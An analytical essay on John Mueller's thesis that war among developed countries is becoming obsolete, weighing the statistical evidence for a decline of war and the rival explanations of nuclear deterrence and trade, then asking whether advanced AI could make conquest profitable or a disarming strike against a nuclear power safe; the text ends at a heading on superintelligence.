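# John Mueller's thesis that major war is obsolete, and whether advanced AI could revive it

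## What Mueller argued

In *Retreat from Doomsday: The Obsolescence of Major War* (1989), the American political scientist John Mueller argued that war among developed countries was dying out, as duelling and slavery had, because people had come to find it repulsive and unwise. He did not claim that war in general was over. He was writing during the Cold War, when wars were under way in Afghanistan, Angola, Lebanon and many other places. He has since restated the thesis in works including *The Remnants of War* (2013) and *War is on the Rocks* (2021).

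Mueller uses "major war" to mean war among developed countries, on the scale of the Second World War or worse. Most writers on AI use it to mean war between great powers, the few states with the most military and economic power, today above all the United States and China. The difference matters for China, which in 1989 was far too poor to count as developed. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

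Mueller's thesis bears on the fear that one state might use AGI to win a war quickly and with few losses, or that its rivals might attack before it could. Both scenarios assume that great powers still weigh war as an option and hold back because the losses would be too great. Reducing those losses might be enough to bring war back, but only if Mueller is wrong about why developed countries stopped fighting each other.

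### War as an idea

Mueller starts from the claim that nothing in human nature or in relations between states requires war. He defends this claim at length in *Quiet Cataclysm* (1995), where he reworked the thesis and answered critics. Sigmund Freud, the philosopher William James and the zoologist Konrad Lorenz all thought people have an aggressive drive that needs an outlet, so war could end only if something else provided one. Mueller accepts that the drive exists, and quotes veterans who loved combat. But he argues that armies need soldiers who attack and hold their fire on command, and that most soldiers go home afterwards and never fight again. Commanders have more trouble keeping frightened men from running away than containing their aggression. Mueller concludes that governments exploit a capacity for violence that they could just as well leave unused.

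Some nations have stopped fighting kinds of war they once fought often. Five hundred years ago the Swiss were fierce fighters who served other rulers as mercenaries, but by 1995 they had stayed out of international war for almost two centuries. The English fought one civil war after another until the seventeenth century and have not fought one since.

The anthropologist Margaret Mead argued in 1940 that war was an invention, like writing or trial by jury, and not an instinct. She added that people give up an invention only when a better one replaces it, as the jury replaced trial by combat. Mueller agrees that war is an invention but argues that it can disappear without a replacement, as dueling did.

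### Duelling and slavery

Gentlemen fought duels for centuries and then stopped. Mueller thinks the improvement in courts over the same period explains little of this, because duellists fought over insults and personal honour, and rarely over the kind of thing a court can settle. They also had access to the law, and in Tennessee some 90 per cent of them were lawyers. As far as Mueller can tell, young men of the same class are just as vain and quick to take offence as they were then, and a duel would still settle the matter, but fighting one doesn't occur to them. Duelling had come to look ridiculous, and it died out without being replaced.

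Slavery, unlike duelling, made money. Mueller relies on the economic historian Stanley Engerman, who found that slavery was never in economic decline and that the Atlantic slave trade was entering a very profitable phase just as the movement to abolish it took off. People can therefore turn against an institution while it still works and is profitable. Mueller gives much of the credit to campaigners, whom he calls idea entrepreneurs. They promote a view for decades, mostly without success, and are ready when events turn in their favour.

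The political scientist Samuel Huntington objected that societies have condemned murder for millennia without getting rid of it. Mueller replied that a murderer can act alone, whereas slavery, formal duelling and war need the support of society, or at least of those who take part. His reply seems right for wars fought by mass armies, but it is less reassuring if a government could ever fight a large war with the cooperation of only a few people.

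The slavery analogy is also weak on enforcement. Revulsion may explain why people wanted slavery gone, but governments had to enforce abolition, and in the United States that took a civil war. No comparable authority exists to enforce the abolition of war.

### What "obsolete" means

Mueller insisted on the word "obsolescent" because he thought major war was becoming obsolete but was not obsolete yet.

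In *Retreat from Doomsday*, Mueller described a progression in which war first becomes "rationally unthinkable", when leaders consider it and reject it, and then "subrationally unthinkable", when it no longer comes up. France and Germany illustrate the second stage. They spent generations fighting each other or preparing to, until 1945. War between them is still possible, since they have armies and many disagreements, but neither government considers it or weighs whether it would be worthwhile. The distinction matters because a judgement that war is not worthwhile can change if a better weapon or a weaker opponent comes along. An option that nobody considers is much less exposed to such changes.

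It is doubtful that the superpowers had got that far, even by Mueller's own account. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), he attributed the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union largely to their contentment with what they held after 1945, their memory of the Second World War and their fear that any fight would escalate into another world war. He thought nuclear weapons were not needed to keep that peace. Leaders weigh reasons like these, so an easy and reliable way to win might have upset the peace between the superpowers without affecting the one between France and Germany.

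### How war lost its standing

Before 1914, respectable people praised war in public. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told Harvard's graduating class of 1895 that war's message was divine. Émile Zola called war life itself, and Igor Stravinsky believed it was necessary for human progress. Opponents of war had formed peace societies from 1815, but few people took much notice until the 1880s. Norman Angell, whose antiwar book *The Great Illusion* became an international bestseller after 1909, remembered friends warning him that the cause would get him classed with cranks. But the movement was gaining ground. In 1911 the British historian G. P. Gooch looked forward with some confidence to a time when war between civilised nations would seem as antiquated as the duel.

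The First World War began three years later, and Mueller considers it the turning point. He does not think its destructiveness explains why. On a high estimate, the war killed about 4.1 per cent of Europe's population. Germany lost about a fifth of its people in the Thirty Years War, and Frederick the Great estimated that Prussia lost a ninth in the Seven Years War. Europeans still treated war as normal after both. The American Civil War is an even better comparison because it also involved conscription and four years of indecisive slaughter, yet Americans soon romanticised it.

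Mueller argues that the new element in 1914 was the public's outlook. For the first time, an organised movement had spent decades telling people that war was barbaric and futile, which gave them a way to understand what they were seeing. Europeans had also lived through long stretches of peace since 1815, and the wars they remembered on their own continent were short, so many expected another short one. Within weeks, Britain made lasting peace one of its war aims, partly from conviction and later also to draw in the Americans, so the winning side was officially fighting to end war.

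The evidence for this change of mind consists largely of quotations, and Mueller concedes that he can measure the shift only by a rough sort of content analysis. John Mearsheimer belongs to the realist school of political science, which explains war mainly by the distribution of power among states. He asked for systematic evidence that Europeans thought war obsolete, and Mueller did not really have any. The quotations do show an enormous change in what public figures could say about war without embarrassment. In *War, ideas, and peace*, an introduction to some of his later essays, Mueller recalls that even reviewers who disagreed with the 1989 book hoped he was right, and he imagines that reviewers a century earlier would have recoiled from it. But a leader can deplore war in every speech and privately keep it as an option, as Adolf Hitler did.

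### The Hitler exception

The Second World War seems to contradict Mueller's claim that the First turned Europeans against war. Charles William Maynes, then the editor of *Foreign Policy*, summarized Mueller's answer in a review also titled *Retreat From Doomsday*. He wrote that Woodrow Wilson, the American president who hoped to end war, would have been right except for one man, Adolf Hitler. Maynes advised readers not to be too sure of this.

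As evidence, Mueller contrasts Germany in 1914, when enthusiasm for war was common, with Germany in the 1930s, when Hitler met reluctance at every level, including among his generals. Hitler told them in 1939 that he alone had the nerve for what was coming. The historian Gerhard Weinberg, who studied Hitler's foreign policy in detail, doubted that any other German leader would have gone to war. Hitler also repeatedly assured audiences, including Germans, that he loathed war, which he would have had little reason to do if the country had wanted one. Benito Mussolini did want a war, but a small one, and he had to deceive his generals to get it.

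Japan fits less well, because the willingness to risk a major war was fairly widespread there and no single leader accounts for it. Mueller attributes this to the First World War having barely touched Japan. His explanation is consistent with his theory but narrows it a good deal, because war aversion restrains only the countries that have acquired it, and some acquire it late.

The German case raises a further difficulty. Many Germans liked Hitler's vision of expansion even if they dreaded the war it would take, and their aversion didn't stop him, because they fought when he ordered it. By Mueller's own account, aversion to war abroad helped Hitler, because other governments assumed that nobody could want another such war and so believed his promises of peace.

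Mueller's thesis can accommodate Hitler as an exception. In 1914 several governments were prepared to go to war and large parts of the public cheered, whereas war in Europe in 1939 took an unusual man with near-total control of a strong state. That change is roughly what Mueller's account would predict. But the war this one man began was the most destructive in history, so the thesis offers much less assurance than the word "obsolete" suggests. Allowing such exceptions also risks making the thesis unfalsifiable, because a defender could always find a leader to blame for a new major war and call it another exception.

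### The objection from anarchy

On the realist view, duelling is the wrong comparison for war, because a gentleman who gave up duelling lived in a state with police and courts, while states have no police above them. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of Mueller's time, argued that states in anarchy must expect conflict and will sometimes fall into violence.

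Part of Mueller's answer is that courts did not take over the duel's role in settling matters of honour, so their existence cannot be what ended duelling. He also objects to the word "anarchy", which he thinks implies chaos, when "unregulated" would describe relations between states just as accurately. He says Waltz's reasoning holds only where people generally accept violence as a suitable way of doing business, because once they stop accepting it there is nothing to regulate. The United States and Japan, for example, disagreed over who should run Okinawa, the sort of territorial question that used to cause wars, and they made a deal. The United States could invade Canada whenever it liked, and no world government prevents it, yet Canadians do not worry about this.

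The answer works for pairs of countries like these, but I would not say it disposes of the objection.

The police never replaced the duel, but a man who refused a challenge could expect the law to protect him if his rival attacked him anyway. A country that renounces war while a strong neighbour does not has no such protection. Mueller more or less concedes this when he describes the 1930s. War-averse countries could accommodate a troublemaker, as Neville Chamberlain tried to do, or arm against him, as Winston Churchill urged, and they concluded that with some countries only arming works. So anarchy matters a great deal until every state strong enough to start a major war has lost interest in doing so.

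### When major war could return

Mueller never called major war impossible, as the Los Angeles Times noted in its 1989 review, *America and Russia*. The reviewer suggested that it could return if a Soviet leadership failed to fix its economy and turned belligerent as a last resort. Mueller's theory cannot rule out such a reversal, because it explains changes of mind only after they have happened. He admits that if campaigners could persuade people to reject war, others might one day persuade them to accept it again.

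Mueller allowed that major war could return if an aggressive leader believed, perhaps correctly, that military ventures need not escalate. In his 1988 article, he considers the two parts of this condition separately. He imagines a lucky, clever fanatic like Hitler taking over a major power, and he imagines the fear of escalation fading until small, cheap wars among major countries look attractive again. He also mentions a major power so afraid of catastrophically losing an arms race that it feels driven to war. He doubted that any of these dangers would necessarily lead to major war.

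The leader might be right that a quick victory is available, which is a difficulty for Mueller's thesis. If major war were fully obsolete, this would matter little, because nobody would be looking for a quick victory. Mueller allows that it could matter, so he accepts that peace among the strongest states still rests partly on the losses a war would bring, and new technology can change those.

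## Whether the record supports the thesis, and what else could explain the peace

Since 1945, no two developed countries have fought the kind of war Mueller had in mind. By 2021 he was also making the broader claim that all war between states was dying out. Using the usual threshold of 1,000 battle-related deaths a year, he counted only four such wars in the previous thirty years: the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, and the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

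The number depends somewhat on how one counts. A thirty-year window ending in July 2021 misses the Gulf War by a few months. The Correlates of War project, whose database most researchers in this debate use, also lists the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, which Mueller leaves out. Even with a few more wars, though, the total would still be small for a world of nearly 200 states.

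### Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, less than eight months after Mueller's article appeared. Ukraine is not a great power and was one of the poorest countries in Europe, so this was not a major war as Mueller or most writers on AI use the term. The invasion therefore doesn't contradict the claim he made in 1989, but it does weaken his broader claim about interstate war, since he had written that aversion to such war had conquered Europe. Russia is also one of the few states that could start a major war, and its president evidently still regarded conquest as an option.

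Mueller (2022), in *The Upside of Putin's Delusions*, argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine would strengthen the norm against war because it had left Russia far worse off, with heavy casualties, a shrinking economy and two long-neutral neighbours, Sweden and Finland, applying to join NATO. He predicted that other rulers would become even more reluctant to start wars. He also now counted only three other interstate wars in thirty years, dropping the one between Azerbaijan and Armenia without explanation. Mueller (2024), in *Rewind and Reconnoiter*, still saw no sign that interstate war was gaining appeal anywhere.

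Mueller concedes more in this defence than he seems to notice. Rulers who hold back because they have watched Russia suffer are weighing the consequences of war, so for them it is at most "rationally unthinkable". Putin boasted in 2014 that his troops could be in Kyiv in two days. Another ruler might conclude from his failure that war is stupid, or only that Putin prepared badly.

The prediction has not done well so far. The United States and Israel have since gone to war with Iran. The International Crisis Group, in a text republished by Security Risks, cites that war and the one in Ukraine as signs that restraints on force are weakening. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, recorded 61 active conflicts involving states in its latest annual update, according to the magazine The International Economy. That is the most since its records began in 1946, although many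 are civil wars.

The peace among the great powers was still holding in early December 2026. In *5 Places World War III Could Break Out in 2027*, the political scientist Robert Farley (2026) listed Taiwan first but saw no obvious reason to expect a Chinese attack in 2027. He worried more that the conflict with Iran, where the US Navy was enforcing a blockade, kept drawing American forces and missiles away from Asia. Mueller has been calmer about China. The Mershon Center's *Vita and Bibliography of John Mueller* (2026) lists a 2025 paper in which he makes "the case against overreaction" in military policy toward China.

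### Whether the peace could be luck

Eighty years without a great-power war might reflect a real change or just luck. In a 2018 study, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether chance could explain the peace, using the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists between 1823 and 2003. He started from a model by the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, in which wars break out at random at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a power law. Under a power law, the probability of a war killing *x* people is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α, so most wars are small and a few are enormous.

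For wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, Clauset estimated the power-law exponent α at 1.53. When α is below 2, the distribution has no finite average, and a long run of small wars gives little information about the size of the next one. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, uses height as an illustration. If Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who had seen a great many of the short people would have no warning of the tallest.

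Clauset defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, a threshold met by the deadliest quarter of wars. Nineteen such wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories, keeping the dates on which wars actually began but drawing each war's size at random from the real sizes. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as free of large wars as the one after 1940, even though the chance that a war would be large stayed constant in the model.

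He also found that the post-war pattern would have to continue for about 100 years beyond 2003 before chance became an implausible explanation by the usual statistical standard. If there were no large wars at all, the wait would be only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled out that possibility.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, a colleague of Mueller's at Ohio State, reached a similar view in *Only the Dead* (2019). He found that conflicts had begun less often since the end of the Cold War, but no long-term decline in how deadly wars become. In the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he put the chance that a war would prove as devastating to the combatants as the First World War, once it passed 1,000 battle deaths, at 2 per cent. If 50 wars each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would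 be about 64 per cent.

Other researchers do find a break. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) found that the pattern of deaths shifted around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and in 1994. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, argue that the standard database is flawed. For the period before the First World War, it includes a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. It therefore shows China at peace until 1884, long after the Opium Wars, and makes the nineteenth century look calmer than it was.

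Spagat and colleagues used a newer database, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Up to 1950, about 1.34 wars began each year. If that rate had continued, about 82 would have begun between 1951 and 2011. Only 49 did, and the probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size, the corresponding probability is about 3 per cent. The evidence for a decline is weaker among much larger wars, partly because there are so few of them. Even at around the median size, the test had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 per cent slowdown, so its failure to find a decline among the largest wars does little to show whether one occurred.

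Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by world population. Spagat and colleagues compare this to using murder rates instead of murder totals, and dividing makes their evidence for a decline much stronger. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that dividing by it almost always produces a decline, and that how deadly a war in Yemen is does not depend on how many people live in Canada. The choice can change the conclusion. In *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), Stijn van Weezel, one of the three who found the break, found no evidence of a decline in raw war sizes.

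Both sides also count wars outside the scope of Mueller's thesis, which is about war between developed countries. Clauset's large wars include the Iran-Iraq War, and Project Mars includes the American Civil War. Developed countries could have stopped fighting each other while wars elsewhere kept the world total steady, a possibility Clauset himself raises.

A rough calculation about great powers alone is more relevant to the question. As an illustration, if wars between great powers arrived at random, once every *T* years on average, the chance of going *t* years without one would be *e*^(−*t*/*T*). For the period from 1945 to 2026, *t* is 81.

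| Assumed average gap between great-power wars | Chance of 81 quiet years (since 1945) | Chance of 73 quiet years (since 1953) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 years | about 13% | about 16% |
| 20 years | about 2% | about 3% |

The last column is for readers who count the Korean War, in which American and Chinese troops fought each other until 1953. Mueller would not call it a major war, because China was poor, but a definition based on great powers should arguably include it.

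Twenty years is probably the better guess. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought each other in the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars, which is about one war every 19 years. However, these wars came in clusters, and the great powers stayed at peace with each other for almost four decades after 1815 without having given up war. The odds favour a real change since 1945, but not overwhelmingly. *Is War in Decline* (2025), an article in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, gives a more sceptical assessment of whether war in general has declined. It describes the changes so far as somewhat superficial and leaves open whether they could deepen into a true decline.

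### Changed attitudes

Mueller attributes the change, if it is real, to attitudes toward war. He thinks other supposed causes of the peace are mostly its effects. France and Germany created the coal and steel community that grew into the European Union because they already wanted peace. He compares this to traffic rules, which people wrote because they did not want to die on the road.

Braumoeller doubts that peaceful attitudes are stable enough to support Mueller's thesis. In *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, a chapter of *Only the Dead*, he reports that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans were willing to risk war to help Britain and France before Germany invaded France in May 1940. By March 1941 the figure was above 70 per cent. Their earlier reluctance may have been sincere, but it faded within a year when the threat changed.

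Peaceful attitudes can also tempt an aggressor. Germany backed Austria-Hungary in 1914 partly because it expected Britain, France and Russia to stay out. Braumoeller adds that Mueller mostly ignores the problem of anarchy. That criticism is unfair, since Mueller answered Waltz at some length. But the American example is a serious difficulty for Mueller, because Americans in 1941 were ready to fight a very large war even though they had not come to admire war.

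### Nuclear deterrence

The usual alternative explanation for the peace is that nuclear weapons made war between the superpowers suicidal. Mueller replied in a 1988 article on the irrelevance of nuclear weapons that the prospect of another Second World War was frightening enough to deter them. He wrote that a jump from a fiftieth-floor window is worse to contemplate than one from the fifth floor, but that anyone reasonably content with life will avoid both.

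He also argues that there was nothing to deter. Soviet leaders believed history would bring them victory through revolutions abroad, so they had no need to risk a war with the West. After the Cold War, historians searched the Soviet archives for plans to attack Western Europe unprovoked. The political scientist Robert Jervis reported that no serious ones had turned up, and the historian Vojtech Mastny found that the Warsaw Pact's war scenarios all assumed NATO would attack first.

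This is good evidence about Soviet intentions, but Soviet leaders were planning in a world that already had nuclear weapons. Successful deterrence would also have left the archives empty of plans for an attack. Mueller answers that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks the Soviets ever wanted to risk such a war. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it doesn't establish what they would have wanted without nuclear weapons.

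Jervis had replied to Mueller directly in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988). He accepted that a conventional world war would have been dreadful, but argued that a country can hope to win one and come out in reasonable shape, as the United States did in 1945. In an all-out nuclear war, both sides would be destroyed whatever happened on the battlefield, possibly within hours, before leaders had time to reconsider. On this view, Mueller's fifth-floor window is a poor comparison for conventional war, because many leaders have gone to war expecting to come through it safely, as Hitler did twenty-one years after the First World War ended.

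Jervis's argument depends on both sides having a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after an enemy strikes first. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an attacker would have to find and sink all of them at nearly the same time. Mobile launchers and hardened silos serve the same purpose. When both countries have such forces, striking first does not protect the attacker from retaliation, and neither side has to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. A country whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground has much weaker protection, and some writers fear that AI could put today's nuclear powers in that position.

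The early Cold War offers a partial test, because the United States had a large nuclear advantage before the Soviet Union could reliably strike back. The United States did not attack, which favours Mueller. But Spagat and colleagues cite the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that much of the American policy community regarded nuclear war as winnable, and even desirable, while that advantage lasted. Opinion moved toward coexistence during and just after the Korean War. Trachtenberg's finding supports Jervis on the superpowers, because people who had stopped considering war would not have needed to be persuaded against it.

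### Trade and the profits of conquest

A third explanation is economic. Countries that trade heavily lose customers and suppliers if they fight. Conquest may also be less profitable than it once was, since an invader can seize farmland or a mine more easily than the skills and cooperation that make a modern economy rich. Human Progress' *The Long Peace* reports the related idea of a "capitalist peace", in which interstate war declined as more countries became democratic, wealthy and economically intertwined.

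The evidence that trade explains the peace is weak. Britain and Germany traded extensively before they went to war in 1914. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* reworks an earlier statistical model of militarised disputes, which include clashes well short of war. When the paper counts only interstate wars instead, the links with trade disappear. Wars are rare enough that the test could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support a large one.

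In *Why Nations Fight* (2010), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that few wars had been fought for material interest. If he is right, falling profits from conquest cannot explain much of the decline in war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits this pattern. Russia sold much of its oil and gas to Europe, and Putin risked that income for aims that had more to do with security, status and his ideas about Russian history.

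### Evidence that could separate the causes

The dates cannot show which explanation is right because the proposed causes all emerged at about the same time. The Second World War ended in 1945, the year nuclear weapons were first used. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own and NATO was founded, and governments were rebuilding world trade in the same period. A break in the statistics around 1950 fits all three explanations, along with others such as American dominance, which Mueller rejected in a 2020 article whose title calls "Pax Americana" a myth.

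Countries that have some of the proposed causes without the others are more informative. Sweden and Norway have no nuclear weapons, and neither plans for war with the other, so mutual nuclear deterrence cannot explain their peace. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought at Kargil a year later. They kept that war small, which suggests nuclear weapons can limit a war between hostile neighbours even when they fail to prevent it.

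Records of what leaders discussed would be better evidence still. If Mueller is right, they should rarely mention the option of attacking another major power. If deterrence kept the peace, they should show officials raising the option and dropping it for fear of retaliation, and if trade did, they should show officials worrying about markets. Such records usually stay secret for decades, and China may never release its own.

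The evidence already public suggests that the explanation for the peace differs from one pair of countries to another. Changed attitudes explain France and Germany well. Fear of escalation seems to matter much more between Washington and Moscow. In March 2022, President Joe Biden considered the possibility of sending American troops to fight Russia in Ukraine but rejected it because, he said, that would mean a third world war.

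## Whether AI could make conquest profitable or victory safe

Where peace depends on fear of escalation, AI could weaken that peace by making conquest more profitable or less risky to attempt. Either could happen without the other, though writers on AI and war often conflate them. A state might be able to defeat its rival safely but find little worth taking, or it might want to conquer a country that it could not attack and survive.

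### What an invader can take

The political scientist Peter Liberman, in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), challenged the idea that an invader can no longer profit from seizing a modern economy. He studied five occupations of industrial societies, from Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War to the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, and found that a ruthless occupier could suppress resistance and extract a good deal of wealth, as Nazi Germany did in Western Europe. But Liberman left out the costs of fighting and sanctions, and he accepted that conquest typically does not pay once they are included.

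Stephen Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, doubted that even this narrower claim holds for the richest countries. Liberman could only study occupations that followed a successful invasion. France fell quickly in 1940, and whatever made it easy to defeat probably also made it easy to occupy. Britain might have been much harder to exploit. Liberman's only case from after 1945 is also his weakest, because a Soviet report estimated in 1988 that Moscow was still subsidising its East European allies by $17 billion a year.

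Brooks's main argument applies even if the population submits. An occupier can ship machines home, but many of them lose much of their value without the people trained to run them. New products need investors, who will hold back because nothing stops an occupier from confiscating the proceeds. An overseer can see whether a labourer is digging but not whether an engineer is thinking, and heavy supervision tends to stifle invention. Firms also spread production across borders, so an invader might capture a factory that makes car transmissions while the engines are made in another country. Brooks inferred these effects rather than measuring them in actual occupations, and he thought none of them was decisive on its own.

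### An economy of chips, power plants and robots

Several of Brooks's obstacles exist because the wealth depends on what people know. If AI models did most of the research and robots did most of the manual work, an occupier would no longer have to stop engineers from leaving or guess whether they were working as hard as they could. It could load its own models onto the captured chips to continue the work.

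Some steps in this argument have published support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if labour's share of income shrank significantly, most income would come from capital and land unless governments redistributed it. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues (2020), in *Productive Pacifists*, link a state's dependence on land rents to its ambitions for territory, which helps explain why some states still have strong economic motives for conquest. But the idea that an automated economy would be as tempting as farmland or oilfields is conjecture. Unlike land, chips become outdated within a few years, so an occupier unable to replace them would hold an asset that was losing value.

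Such an economy would also be easy to ruin. A data centre is a large, fragile building that needs a constant electricity supply, and its owners could erase the models before they left. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, Brundage discusses chips with remote off-switches as a way to enforce international agreements. The same switches could make captured chips useless to an invader.

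AI might also remove a restraint on war by making trade less necessary. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sketches a scenario in which automated mines, farms and factories make countries more self-sufficient, so that diplomacy through trade becomes less effective. The scenario is hypothetical and has no data behind it. The evidence that trade kept the peace is also weak, so a decline in trade might not make war much more likely.

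AI could also make conquest less attractive. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world without taking anyone's territory, if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It might also manage this by claiming resources in space. A country growing that fast would have little use for its neighbour's factories. A country falling behind might want them more, but it would be the weaker side.

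### Taiwan's chip plants

Conquest for the sake of AI looks most plausible in Taiwan, because its plants make most of the world's most advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI chips as the currency of economic power. If this is right, a small island holds one of the most valuable industrial assets in the world.

An invader would have trouble capturing chip plants intact. The plants need extremely clean air, steady power and machines aligned to within a few billionths of a metre, so a stray missile or a few determined employees could stop production. The most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits, come from a single Dutch company, and many of the chip designs come from the United States. Like Brooks's invader with the transmission factory, China would hold one vital stage of production and depend on hostile countries for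 the rest.

Brooks allowed for an exception when a conqueror captures production of an important component that few others supply, since it can charge heavily for the component until customers find a substitute. Taiwan's chips fit that description better than almost anything else, but China could use this leverage only if the plants kept running, and the plants' foreign suppliers could prevent that.

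Beijing might still gain from the plants' destruction if the United States depended on them more than China did, because their loss would narrow the American lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, judged in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), that China could make good enough AI chips with its own older manufacturing process, though at a higher cost. That makes the idea more plausible, but it remains conjecture. It is also a reason to destroy the plants, which an attacker could do without occupying Taiwan. China's claim to the island is much older than the AI industry, so the plants could at most add to an existing motive.

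### The case for a safe victory

People who claim that AI could make victory safe usually predict that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it can get its way against all others indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first state to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, would gain such a position. On this view, AI that can do AI research turns a small lead into a large one, and the leader then uses its AI to invent weapons that its rivals cannot match. The doctrine also assumes that the leader can keep control of its own AI.

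Aschenbrenner makes the case most vividly, using the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of twenty or thirty years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could produce an equally lopsided war.

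Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy is weak evidence about a war between the United States and China unless AI can also defeat a nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner thinks it can, with better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He acknowledges that unknown scientific limits and "many frictions" could slow things down, but he does not think they would save a military that lacked superintelligence.

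Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish dominance below the nuclear level from a "strategic monopoly", in which one state could reshape the world on its own terms. A state with only the former could win a conventional war and still lose its cities to nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any AI project that came close to a monopoly, which would make a monopoly hard to reach.

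The most specific worry about nuclear forces concerns submarines. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade of work would then produce a century's worth of progress, and the science would have overtaken America's new Columbia-class missile submarines before the last of the twelve was first deployed. For example, magnetic sensors built from superconductors that work at higher temperatures could make it practical to detect metal hulls across large areas of ocean. The tenfold speed-up is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast.

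### What a disarming strike would require

The political scientist James Fearon answers the case for decisive advantage in his chapter of the RAND collection. He argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that destroys all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops nearly all of them.

The first strike would have to destroy every submarine and mobile launcher, any bombers hidden or in the air, and any buried stores of weapons. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as intended. Suppose the enemy keeps 300 weapons in separate places and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the chance for each weapon rises to 99.9 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 74 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-four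 risk that at least one survives.

The attacker also could not know whether its true success rate was 99 or 99.9 per cent. Engineers can make an air traffic system reliable because it runs every day and they learn from its failures, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. AI could build better simulations, but Fearon points out that nobody could tell whether their forecasts were more accurate or badly misleading.

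A cyberattack that disabled the whole arsenal at once would remove the need to find each weapon. Fearon replies that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow it with bombing or overthrow the government. The defender can also cut its command systems off from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes to authenticate orders.

Missile defence has the same testing problem, and the enemy has more ways around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys multiply the number of targets. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also deliver bombs without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the enemy's country or releasing underwater drones near its ports. He links Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, to Russian fears about American missile defences. He also reports a colleague's suggestion that,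 if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States could move its missile submarines into Lake Superior and Russia could use Lake Baikal.

Some of these remedies are themselves alarming, and Fearon accepts that a race to restore deterrence would be expensive and dangerous. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reach a similar view, though they start out more pessimistic. They expect AI to weaken or get around parts of the present American defence system, but they think a state with many different means of retaliation could probably always keep the ability to strike back, at the risk of an arms race.

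Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth matters against a nuclear state. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, about 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive. Fearon compares war in that era to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the Kim family would accept a very high risk to stay in power. North Korea would therefore still be dangerous to invade even if an AI boom made a rival richer.

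Nuclear weapons alone do not explain why North Korea has not been invaded. It went uninvaded for more than fifty years before its first nuclear test in 2006, protected by its alliance with China and by artillery within range of Seoul. The example still supports Fearon's narrower point that a huge advantage in money and weapons does not make an invasion safe.

### Whether these limits would bind a superintelligence

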